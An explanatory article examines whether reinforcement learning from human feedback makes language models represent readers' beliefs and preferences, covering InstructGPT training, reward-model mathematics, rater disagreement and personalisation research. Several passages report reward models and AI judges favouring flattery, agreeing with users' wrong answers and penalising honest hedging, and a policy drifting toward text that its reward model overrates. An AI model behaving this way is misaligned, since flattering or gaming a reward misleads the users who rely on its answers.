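# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback lead language models to model human mental states and preferences?

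## The claim that models lack a model of the reader, and how human feedback enters training

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most public chatbots start out as such a predictor and then go through further training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the network's answers, and the developer adjusts the network to produce answers more like the ones those people preferred. Researchers disagree about whether this training leads a network to represent what people believe and want.

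The best-known claim that language models lack a model of the reader predates ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote that the text a language model generates does not rest on communicative intent, a model of the world, or "any model of the reader's state of mind". They argued that it could not, "because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and because the machine cannot share thoughts.

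The passage contrasts machines with human speakers, who share common ground and know that they share it, intend to convey something, and "model each others' mental states as they communicate". Bender and colleagues argue that people writing for strangers use the same faculties as people talking face to face, and that readers who know nothing about a writer still form a partial picture of who that person is and what they take for granted. Readers do the same with machine-generated text, and on this account its apparent coherence comes only from the reader.

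*Stochastic Parrots* defines a language model as a system trained on string prediction, that is, on estimating how likely a token is given the text around it. Its running example of fluent output comes from GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. In a retrospective post, Bender (2026) dates the writing of the paper to September and October 2020, when such models were mostly not yet used to generate text. The paper's stated reason for claiming that models lack a model of the reader therefore describes networks trained on text prediction alone, without anyone reading the output and giving feedback on it. RLHF adds people who do this, so the claim needs to be reconsidered in light of what those people do and how much of it reaches the network.

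### One prompt through the stages of training

OpenAI set the template for training with human feedback in January 2022 with a family of models called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes their training in detail. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, explained the change to journalists using the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old.

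GPT-3 was first trained to predict text, using a huge quantity of web pages and books. Each training step adjusted the network's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a request as something to answer. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports that GPT-3 might well follow the Moon-landing prompt with more prompts, asking for explanations of climate change and the big bang for a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 instead explains gravity, relativity and the Big Bang themselves. Leike told Axios that the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Kahn's version fits that explanation better, since a page with one such request is quite likely a list of them. Ouyang and colleagues print a real output of this kind. Their prompt asked,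 in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 produced three more story requests.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the network to imitate answers written by people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that partly assessed how they handled sensitive material, and had them write good answers to prompts. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote most of these themselves, because customers at the time seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. If the Moon-landing prompt were in the set, a contractor would write two or three short sentences that a child could follow, and the network would train on them much as it trained on web pages, by raising the probability of each next token. The contractor would have to think about what a six-year-old knows, but the network would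 be trained only on the resulting answer.

After that, the contractors mostly ranked answers instead of writing them. For each of roughly 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from the partly trained models, with ties allowed. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36. Four answers to the Moon-landing prompt might be a couple of plain sentences about people flying there and taking pictures, an accurate paragraph on orbital rendezvous, a charming story in which the astronauts meet somebody, and a list of further requests. Any rater (a person who compares or scores answers) would presumably put the list last. The order of the rest is less obvious and depends on the instructions. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations.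 Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most of the comparisons.

People cannot score every answer in a long training run, so OpenAI trained a second network, called the reward model, to do it for them. OpenAI made this 6-billion-parameter network from a GPT-3 model by replacing the final layer, which turns the network's activity into tokens, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer, and it is trained so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one over the other. Suppose the plain Moon answer gets 1.2 and the paragraph on orbital rendezvous gets −0.3. The scores don't show why the plain answer did better. They could reflect sentence length, a learned link between "6-year-old" and easy vocabulary, or something richer about what children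 understand.

Reinforcement learning starts only at this point. The language model, now called the policy, receives one of about 31,000 prompts that customers had submitted. It generates one answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these episodes. None had a second turn, so the policy never received a reader's reaction or follow-up question.

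A policy trained on the score alone can drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the supervised model that the policy started as. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, and leaving aside one further term, training maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [ *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*) ]

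Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability the policy now gives the answer, *π*₀ is the probability the supervised model gave it, and *β* is a constant, which the InstructGPT team set at 0.02. If training has made an answer a thousand times more probable, the penalty is about 0.14 points. The further term is ordinary text prediction. The team mixed it back in at this stage because the tuned models had become worse at some academic benchmarks, so the standard InstructGPT kept training partly on text prediction. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and training a new reward model on them.

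After this training, according to Axios, the model's answer to the Moon-landing prompt begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", then describes how they sent the pictures back so that everyone could see them. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several, so InstructGPT is a poor guide to how developers train models in 2026. Developers also use other language models as judges, which grade answers against written criteria, and automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation reaches the known result. The automatic checks have little to do with readers, since a program passes or fails its tests regardless of who asked for it. An AI judge's grade may reflect human preferences, but only indirectly, through the judge's training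 and the criteria it is given. An argument that starts from human feedback therefore covers only part of what shapes a current model, and the size of that part depends on how much the developer relies on each source.

### What "a model of the reader" can mean

The phrase covers at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others.

A general preference estimate describes what people on the whole prefer. A caterer who has never met the guests uses one when she orders more chicken than liver. The reward model is built to be such an estimate, at least for the people who rated. To test whether it also held for other people, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters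 they had trained on. So the reward models had learned more than individual quirks, although all five groups came from the same small pool of contractors.

A reader-state representation is an internal state that tracks what a particular reader believes, knows or wants. A pharmacist forms one when she realises from a customer's question that he thinks two brands of the same painkiller are different drugs, and she corrects the mistake before answering. In a network, the counterpart would be a pattern of internal activity that changes when the reader's beliefs change. The distinction between this and a preference estimate is not always clear. "People who mention a six-year-old like short words" is a generalisation about preferences, but applying it also adjusts the answer to the audience. The Moon-landing answer fits either description. A prompt that added that this child knows all about rockets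 but thinks the Moon is a lamp would separate the two better, because a good answer would then depend on a belief that few other readers share.

Communicative intention goes further still, because it means choosing words in order to change what the reader thinks. A dinner guest who remarks that it is getting late wants her host to conclude that she would like to go home. She also wants him to reach that conclusion partly by recognising that this is why she said it, and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account, this second intention is what makes the remark communication. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues write that a larger system may steer a language model toward a certain style or topic without having any communicative intent. One way to tell the two apart, they write, is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

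In their 2021 sentence, they deny in separate phrases that language models have communicative intent or a model of the reader's state of mind. They do not mention general preference estimates, and had little reason to, since the models they discussed had no reward model.

Psychologists have a related concept, theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The usual illustration involves a false belief. Anna puts her chocolate in the cupboard and goes out, and her brother moves it to the fridge. Someone with a theory of mind expects Anna to look in the cupboard, because she thinks the chocolate is there. Theory of mind overlaps with reader-state representation, but a network could predict where Anna, a character in a story, will look without tracking what its user believes. It could also track one narrow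 fact about the user, such as how much chemistry they know, and still get Anna wrong.

### Incentive and capacity, rater and reader

RLHF may create an incentive to model the reader by rewarding answers that take the reader into account. Whether the network can model the reader is a separate question, and it may have learned to do so from text prediction, before RLHF.

OpenAI's own description of InstructGPT gives some support to the view that the capacity came first. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike suggest that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. They argue this because the later training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original text prediction. Ouyang and colleagues report consistent figures for computing power, with the largest model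 taking 4.9 petaflop/s-days of supervised fine-tuning and 60 of reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second).

The prompts that customers wrote also support this view. One schematic example of a request to the untuned GPT-3 opens with "My second grader asked me what this passage means", gives the passage, introduces a plain version that a second grader could understand, and stops there, so that child-level prose is the likely continuation. The corresponding example for InstructGPT just asks for a summary for a second-grade student. Customers presumably had some reason to write the longer prompt. If it worked, a pure text predictor could already adapt its language to an audience described in the text, and tuning made the extra framing unnecessary. Raters' preferences hint at this too.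 They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when the team gave GPT-3 a prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode, so a better prompt closed part of the gap without any tuning.

Tuning could still teach a model something specific about readers, even with a small share of the computing budget. The 2% figure describes one set of models from 2022, and the argument from scale is weaker when a developer uses far more computing for the later stages. But good reader-modelling in a tuned model is not by itself evidence that RLHF produced it. Showing that requires comparing the tuned model with its base model, the version trained only to predict text.

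The reader is the person the model's text addresses in use, which in a chat means the user. The rater, who provides the feedback, is usually someone else. The Moon-landing prompt involves three people: the adult who typed it, the child who will hear the answer, and a contractor who has met neither of them. Only the contractor's ranking enters the training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were not the users who wrote the prompts, so a rater could misread what a user intended, and that raters could not see the setting in which an answer would appear.

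OpenAI asked raters to infer what the user wanted as best they could, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Under its guidelines for the final evaluations, answering the question a user meant to ask counts as helpful, even if the user asked it badly. In borderline cases, raters are to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task. This rule is sensible, but the signal is indirect, because whatever the reward model learns about readers comes through raters imagining themselves as the reader.

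The raters who did this imagining were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and asked them about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only to have fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific set of people, mainly the raters and themselves.

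Whether RLHF leads language models to model human mental states and preferences depends on what kind of model is meant. RLHF might reward a policy only for fitting a general estimate of what people like, or also for tracking what a particular reader believes and wants, or even for choosing words to change those beliefs and wants. If a tuned model does any of these things, it may have learned to do so from the feedback or from the text prediction that came before. The person it represents may be the actual reader or a contractor's idea of a reader.

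## What the reward model learns about people

Developers usually fit the reward model's scores to raters' choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. The probability that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is

1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)]))

where *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the two scores. This is the logistic function of the difference between them, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1.0 gives about 73%, and the Moon-landing scores of 1.2 and −0.3, which differ by 1.5, give about 82%.

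For each comparison, the training loss is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the formula gave to the answer the rater chose. If *A* leads by 1.0 and the rater chose *A*, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose *B*, the loss is 1.31, and the training step shifts the scores toward *B* by more than it would have shifted them toward *A*. Only the difference between scores matters. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. A score by itself therefore does not measure how much anyone likes an answer.

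The training data contains only the prompts, the answers and which answer the rater chose. It does not record who the rater was, what they knew about the subject or why they chose that answer. One contractor might pick the plain Moon answer because she has a six-year-old at home, and another might pick it because he is tired and it is short, but both choices produce the same training data.

### What happens when raters disagree

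Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer short answers, 40% always prefer long ones, and nothing in the prompts tells the two groups apart. The loss is lowest when the formula gives the short answer a 60% chance of winning, which requires a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That difference doesn't match any rater's preference, because fitting someone who always chooses the same length would take a very large difference, positive for short answers and negative for long ones. The same 0.41 would also fit a group of identical raters who each choose the short answer six times out of ten, so a developer who has pooled the comparisons anonymously can't use them to tell a divided population from an undecided one.

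*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. With preferences evenly split, the reward model gives the two replies nearly equal scores, which suits neither user.

This averaging applies only to differences that the text does not reveal. If people who write "quick question" tend to prefer short answers, the network can learn to score short answers higher for those prompts. Bradley-Terry training therefore rewards using clues about the person asking, if the clues are in the prompt and raters' choices vary with them.

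Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, the instructions they followed and human error. They prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that raters prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

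The Borda winner can differ from the answer that most people like best. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers short, medium, long, and the other 40% rank them medium, long, short. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The medium answer beats the short one only 40% of the time but beats the long one every time, which averages to 0.7. The medium answer gets the highest score even though a majority prefers the short one. Without the long answer, which nobody ranked first, the short answer would have won.

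Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers are well off and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores answers that mention it about 1.39 lower than answers that don't, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

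How much the disagreement distorts the scores depends on how it is distributed across answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to every answer, the scores still rank answers by their average value to people. In general, however, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has. So a reward model may predict people's choices very well and still be wrong about how much the answers matter to them.

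The team also tested a case in which the hidden context was the raters' instructions. In a public dataset from the AI developer Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion the rater used. The researchers measured how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did so for 52.4% of the prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness data for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%.

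As a remedy, they propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that hidden context matters for that answer. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The range still does not show which raters would give the high scores and which the low ones.

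### How far raters agree, with each other and with themselves

InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, but two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports low kappas for two collections of human comparisons, 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. It uses a version of the statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

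Raters may disagree because some are careless, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement can also come from ambiguous material, different interpretations or different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each of these raters could be consistent and still rank the same answers differently from the others.

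Ghafouri and colleagues focus on raters who disagree with themselves. They searched two datasets for cases where one person had scored the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, about 20% of these near-duplicate pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of scores for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a reworded version at 0.

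The team then sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater gave clearly different scores to identical text. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real opinion and answered because the task required an answer. Another 32% were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One rater scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

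The team selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these percentages do not describe ratings in general. The team also accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. But the inconsistency did not average out across raters. The more consistent raters in PluriHarms scored requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

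### What reward models respond to in practice

A reward model can lower its loss by using any feature of the text that correlates with raters' choices, whether or not the raters cared about it. Researchers have found many such features. JudgeBiasBench, a test that *BiasReducer* (2026) uses, covers length, appeals to authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, agreement with the user, emotional tone and concreteness.

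Length is the best-known bias, and its effect has changed as developers have tried to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when lengths were similar, but it usually picked the padded correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite fault and scored the wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was padded.

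Some of the link between length and score is legitimate, since a longer answer often contains more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the additional words are informative, and that the rise mostly levels off after about 100 tokens. A reward model whose scores did not depend on length at all would probably predict what people want less accurately.

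The effect of confidence is harder to defend. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the one without the hedge higher, although a reader would be better off with the warning. Scores also correlated weakly with how closely an answer's style resembled the output of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 in some cases.

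A reward model that responds to style may be correctly predicting what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the scores from four reward models with human judgments. The team used a language model to rewrite answers, adding one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or a list format, and changing as little else as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' scores conflicted with the majority's choice on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people do seem to like.

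Across the study's five features, adding more of a feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (an average correlation of −0.12) but made a reward model more likely to score it higher (+0.36). The team traced part of this to the training data, where an answer with jargon was preferred over one without it 54.4% of the time. That small preference may have had another cause, such as experts giving better answers and also using more technical terms. A reward model can learn to separate jargon from quality only if the data includes good answers without jargon and bad answers with it. However, the training labels did not come from the people who judged the rewritten pairs, so some of the gap between people and the reward model may be a difference between the two groups.

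### Reward models for individual users

Variational preference learning, a method from Poddar and colleagues, gives the reward model information about the rater that it would otherwise lack. It uses a handful of comparisons that one user has already made, and doesn't ask for anyone's age, job or opinions. A language model converts the answers in those comparisons into lists of numbers, and a second network, the encoder, condenses them into one short list, *z*, which represents that user. The reward model then scores each new answer using both the text and *z*. Training fits the scores to users' choices with the same Bradley-Terry formula, and adds a penalty that keeps *z* close to a standard default unless the user's comparisons support moving it.

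The team tested the method on simulated users. Using answers that GPT-4 had scored for several qualities, it created one user who always chose the more helpful answer and another who always chose the more honest one, then removed the pairs on which they agreed. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, correctly predicted 49.8% of the remaining choices, about what a single score must get when two users always disagree. The personalised version predicted 74.8%. With four simulated users, the ordinary model predicted 53.5% and the personalised version 61.5%.

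In a later test with larger Llama 3 models, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found almost no benefit from variational preference learning on this kind of data. With four types of user and an 8-billion-parameter model, the method predicted 57.1% of choices correctly, against 57.4% for an ordinary reward model. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Kim and Kim's ordinary reward models also scored well above 50% with two types of user. The encoder gave every user the same *z*. Kim and Kim suggest this happened because preferences about complicated text are noisy and hard to condense, and because the reward model could already make decent predictions from the prompt and answer alone, so training led it to ignore *z*.

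Their fix gives each user an imaginary opposite who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. They train the encoder so that the opposite user's *z* points in the opposite direction, which forces *z* to depend on what the user chose. This raised accuracy to 62.2% with four types of user, and from 62.7% to 63.7% with two. The gains are modest, and the users were still simulated. The earlier failure is more informative about RLHF in general. Even with information about the user and a method designed to use it, training could produce only a general preference estimate, because that estimate predicted choices well enough.

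Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed *Personalized RewardBench* as a test closer to real use. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of things that the person asking wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered those things and one designed to leave them out. The best reward model tested, Gemini-3-Flash acting as a judge, picked the answer that suited the user 75.94% of the time in its best subject area of the three.

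Ma and colleagues read this as a sign that current reward models are poor at personalisation. But in the main test they withheld the user's history from the models, because ordinary reward models are not trained to use such histories and do worse when given them. A model that knows nothing about the user cannot personalise, so the 76% mostly measures how well a model can guess a user's wishes from the question and from what people usually want. The answers that suited the user were also somewhat better in general. Human checkers rated their helpfulness at about 4.9 out of 5, and that of the other answers between 4.3 and 4.6.

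Reward models built for personalisation did worse than many of the general ones. Variational preference learning scored between 58% and 67% across the three areas. The method from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which builds a prompt around a persona inferred for the user, scored between 58% and 62%, only slightly above an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. The test put these methods at a disadvantage because the dataset has only one question per user, and some of the methods need several. Still, there is little evidence so far that a reward model can learn much about a new user from a few choices.

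### AI judges and users' own ratings

Replacing paid raters with an AI judge removes some of the hidden context. The judge is the same every time, it does not get tired, and the developer knows its instructions. But the reward model then learns about people only to the extent that the judge's choices match theirs.

AI judges match human preferences imperfectly. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a small test on 209 pairs of answers, in which the judge could call either answer better or declare a tie. GPT-4 agreed with highly trained in-house raters 64% of the time and with raters hired from the general public 44% of the time, while guessing among the three options would give about a third. Bharadwaj and colleagues found large gaps with later models too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from people most over long and vague answers, and they chose flattering answers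 far more often than people did. An AI judge may well be more consistent than a group of contractors, but it can still make systematic errors about what people prefer.

When a chat product collects ratings through a thumbs-up button, the rater is the person who asked the question. Users know what they meant and what they already believed, while a contractor would have to guess. If users with different beliefs rate the same kind of answer differently, and their messages hint at those beliefs, the reward model can predict ratings more accurately by using the hints. Ratings from users are probably the form of feedback that most directly rewards attention to the reader's state of mind.

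Feedback from users has its own problems. A thumbs-up rates only one answer, so the developer has to predict the rating itself or construct a comparison from separate ratings. Only some users press the button, and they may not be typical. People who ask a question because they don't know the answer often struggle to judge whether the reply is right. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients at the time instead of what helps them later. Ratings can also still depend on hidden context, as in the Pell Grant example, where customers were rating answers for themselves.

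### Does predicting a choice mean representing the mind behind it?

There is a simple argument that the reward model learns about people's mental states. Preferences are mental states, so a network that predicts them carries information about mental states. Raters' choices also depend on what they want and believe. For example, a rater picks the plain answer about the Moon landing because she wants the child to understand and believes that a six-year-old will not follow a paragraph on orbital rendezvous. A model that simply favored short words would predict that choice, but it would fail when an engineer asks about the same landing. Over tens of thousands of varied prompts, the argument goes, the most efficient way to predict what raters choose is to represent what they want and what they think the reader knows.

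The first step is sound, but it shows only that the reward model estimates general preferences, as the caterer did without knowing any of her guests. The second step depends on how well a network can predict choices without representing their causes, and the evidence on jargon, hedging and length suggests that it can do so quite well. A network that had learned a few thousand associations like the one between "six-year-old" and short words would predict many choices correctly without representing any beliefs.

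The same choice can also have different causes. A rater may pick the longer of two answers because she wants detail, or because she wrongly believes that it is the accurate one. The label is the same either way, so the loss does not push the network to separate her wants from her beliefs unless other comparisons distinguish them. Sometimes there is very little to represent, as when scores of 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" do not reflect anyone's settled view. Preferences that people construct on the spot are a weaker objection, because they are still judgements, with causes that a network could in principle track.

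The argument from prediction shows that representing mental states would help a reward model, but not that any reward model does so. A better test would change what the user believes and hold everything else as constant as possible. Fein and colleagues did something close to this when they added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward models had scored correctly without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model, so the scores did respond to the user's stated belief. A reward model that represented this belief and had learned to reward agreement with it would behave this way, but so would one that had only learned to give higher scores to answers that match something in the prompt.

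## What the reward gives the language model a reason to represent

Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains against its scores and has no contact with the raters. Its objective is the average score minus the KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm in that penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The main part of the objective for a prompt *x* is therefore

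average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* KL(*π*, *π*₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out which policy would maximise this. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

*π*\*(*y* | *x*) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

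where *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's score, and rescales the results.

Rearranging the formula gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log [*π*\*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)] + *β* log *Z*(*x*). Substituting this into the objective cancels the *π*₀ terms and leaves *β* log *Z*(*x*) − *β* KL(*π*, *π*\*). The policy does not affect the first term, and the KL divergence is smallest when *π* equals *π*\*, so *π*\* maximizes the objective.

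The two Moon-landing answers scored 1.2 and −0.3. If the starting model gave them equal probability and *β* were 1, the best policy would give the plain answer about 4.5 times as often as the paragraph on orbital rendezvous. With InstructGPT's *β* of 0.02, the ratio would be more than 10³². A real training run is unlikely to reach that ratio, but the formula still shows the direction in which the reward shifts the model.

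Information about the reader can affect the best policy only by changing the starting model's probabilities or the scores. If every answer to a prompt has the same score, the scores cancel out and the best policy answers that prompt exactly as the starting model would.

### When a clue about the reader is worth using

Suppose half of the people who ask how a painkiller works are novices, who prefer a plain answer, and half are experts, who prefer a technical one. Each prompt contains a cue, such as the drug's chemical name, that indicates the person's group correctly 80% of the time. The reward is 1 if the answer is the kind the person prefers and 0 otherwise.

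A policy that ignores the cue earns 0.5 on average, whichever answers it gives. One that always follows the cue earns 0.8, or 0.3 more. The KL penalty weakens this incentive. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the best policy would follow the cue 65% of the time with a *β* of 1, and 95% of the time with a *β* of 0.2.

Real prompts contain many clues about who is asking, including vocabulary, spelling and what the person says they have already tried. If three independent clues are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The reward therefore favours combining clues into a single estimate of the person. An internal state that held this estimate would be a simple reader-state representation.

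In this example, the people who asked the question also rated the answers. Suppose instead that the raters ignore the cue, and half of them like plain answers and half like technical ones. Then both answers earn an average of 0.5 on every prompt, so using the cue doesn't increase the reward. If 70% of these raters like technical answers, a policy that always gives the technical answer earns 0.7, while one that follows the cue still earns 0.5, so the reward favors ignoring the cue.

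OpenAI asked its raters to work out what the user wanted. If a rater does this by taking the cue at face value, the policy that follows the cue earns a reward of 1.0, even though its answers suit only 80% of the actual readers. Following a subtler clue that the rater missed would not raise the reward, and would lower it whenever that clue contradicted the obvious one. So the reward gives the policy a reason to represent readers as raters imagine them.

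A missing incentive doesn't remove an ability the model already has. If the starting model follows the cue 70% of the time and all scores are equal, the best policy also follows it 70% of the time. A tuned model could therefore adapt to its readers even though the feedback never encouraged it to.

### The reward model as an imagined listener

Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, interprets the same mathematics as a theory of communication. In his account, a speaker with an intention *z*\* in a context *c* chooses an utterance *u*, and a listener infers an intention from the utterance. In his example, the context is a passage about a man's morning routine, the intention is to give a concise and faithful summary, and the utterance is the summary. The speaker does best by choosing the utterance most likely to make the listener infer *z*\*.

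An ideal speaker would have a perfect copy of the listener and could try every possible sentence on it. Real speakers have limited computing power, so Nguyen gives them two cheaper components. A base speaker proposes plausible utterances, and a "theory-of-mind listener" estimates what the real listener would infer from each one. The bounded pragmatic speaker multiplies the two:

*S*(*u* | *z*\*, *c*) ∝ *S*_base(*u* | *z*\*, *c*) × *L*(*z*\* | *u*, *c*)

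Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and *L* is the imagined listener's probability of inferring the right intention. The formula generalizes the Rational Speech Act model, in which speakers choose their words by reasoning about how a listener will interpret them.

It would take far too long to compute this distribution over all possible sentences. Variational inference gets around the problem by taking a distribution that is easier to use, here a language model *S*_θ, and adjusting it until its KL divergence from the difficult one is as small as possible. Apart from a constant, that divergence is the average over the language model's own utterances of

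log *S*_θ − log *S*_base − log *L*

Nguyen then makes two substitutions. The base speaker becomes *S*₀, the language model before reinforcement learning. The listener's probability becomes proportional to exp(*R*(*u*)/*β*), where *R* is the reward model's score, so log *L* is *R*/*β* plus a constant. Multiplying everything by *β* then gives

*β* KL(*S*_θ, *S*₀) − average of *R*(*u*)

This is the RLHF objective with its sign reversed, so minimising it maximises the original. In Nguyen's terms, RLHF fits the language model to a bounded pragmatic speaker whose imagined listener is the reward model. Korbak and his co-authors had already derived the same equivalence without a listener, treating the starting model as a Bayesian prior, exp(*r*/*β*) as the evidence, and the tuned model as an approximation of the posterior.

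Nguyen points out that the reward model is an incomplete model of a listener. A full model would be a table with a row for every intention and a column for every utterance. The reward model supplies only the row for the target intention. It estimates how well a summary comes across as concise and faithful, but not what else the listener might conclude from it. A score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether the summary should be shorter or more accurate. The reward model also predicts only a person's immediate judgement, so it leaves out what they do later, such as cooking from a poisonous recipe. Nguyen adds that a tuned model could still learn to reason about such things in other ways, for example by imitating written records of human thought.

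The interpretation faces a more basic problem, because the derivation works for any reward. It would still hold if the reward were the number of words in the answer, up to some maximum. With a *β* of 10, ten additional words would multiply an answer's weight by about 2.7. By the same algebra, RLHF would be fitting the model to a speaker whose listener understands long answers better than short ones, even though nothing in the calculation measures understanding.

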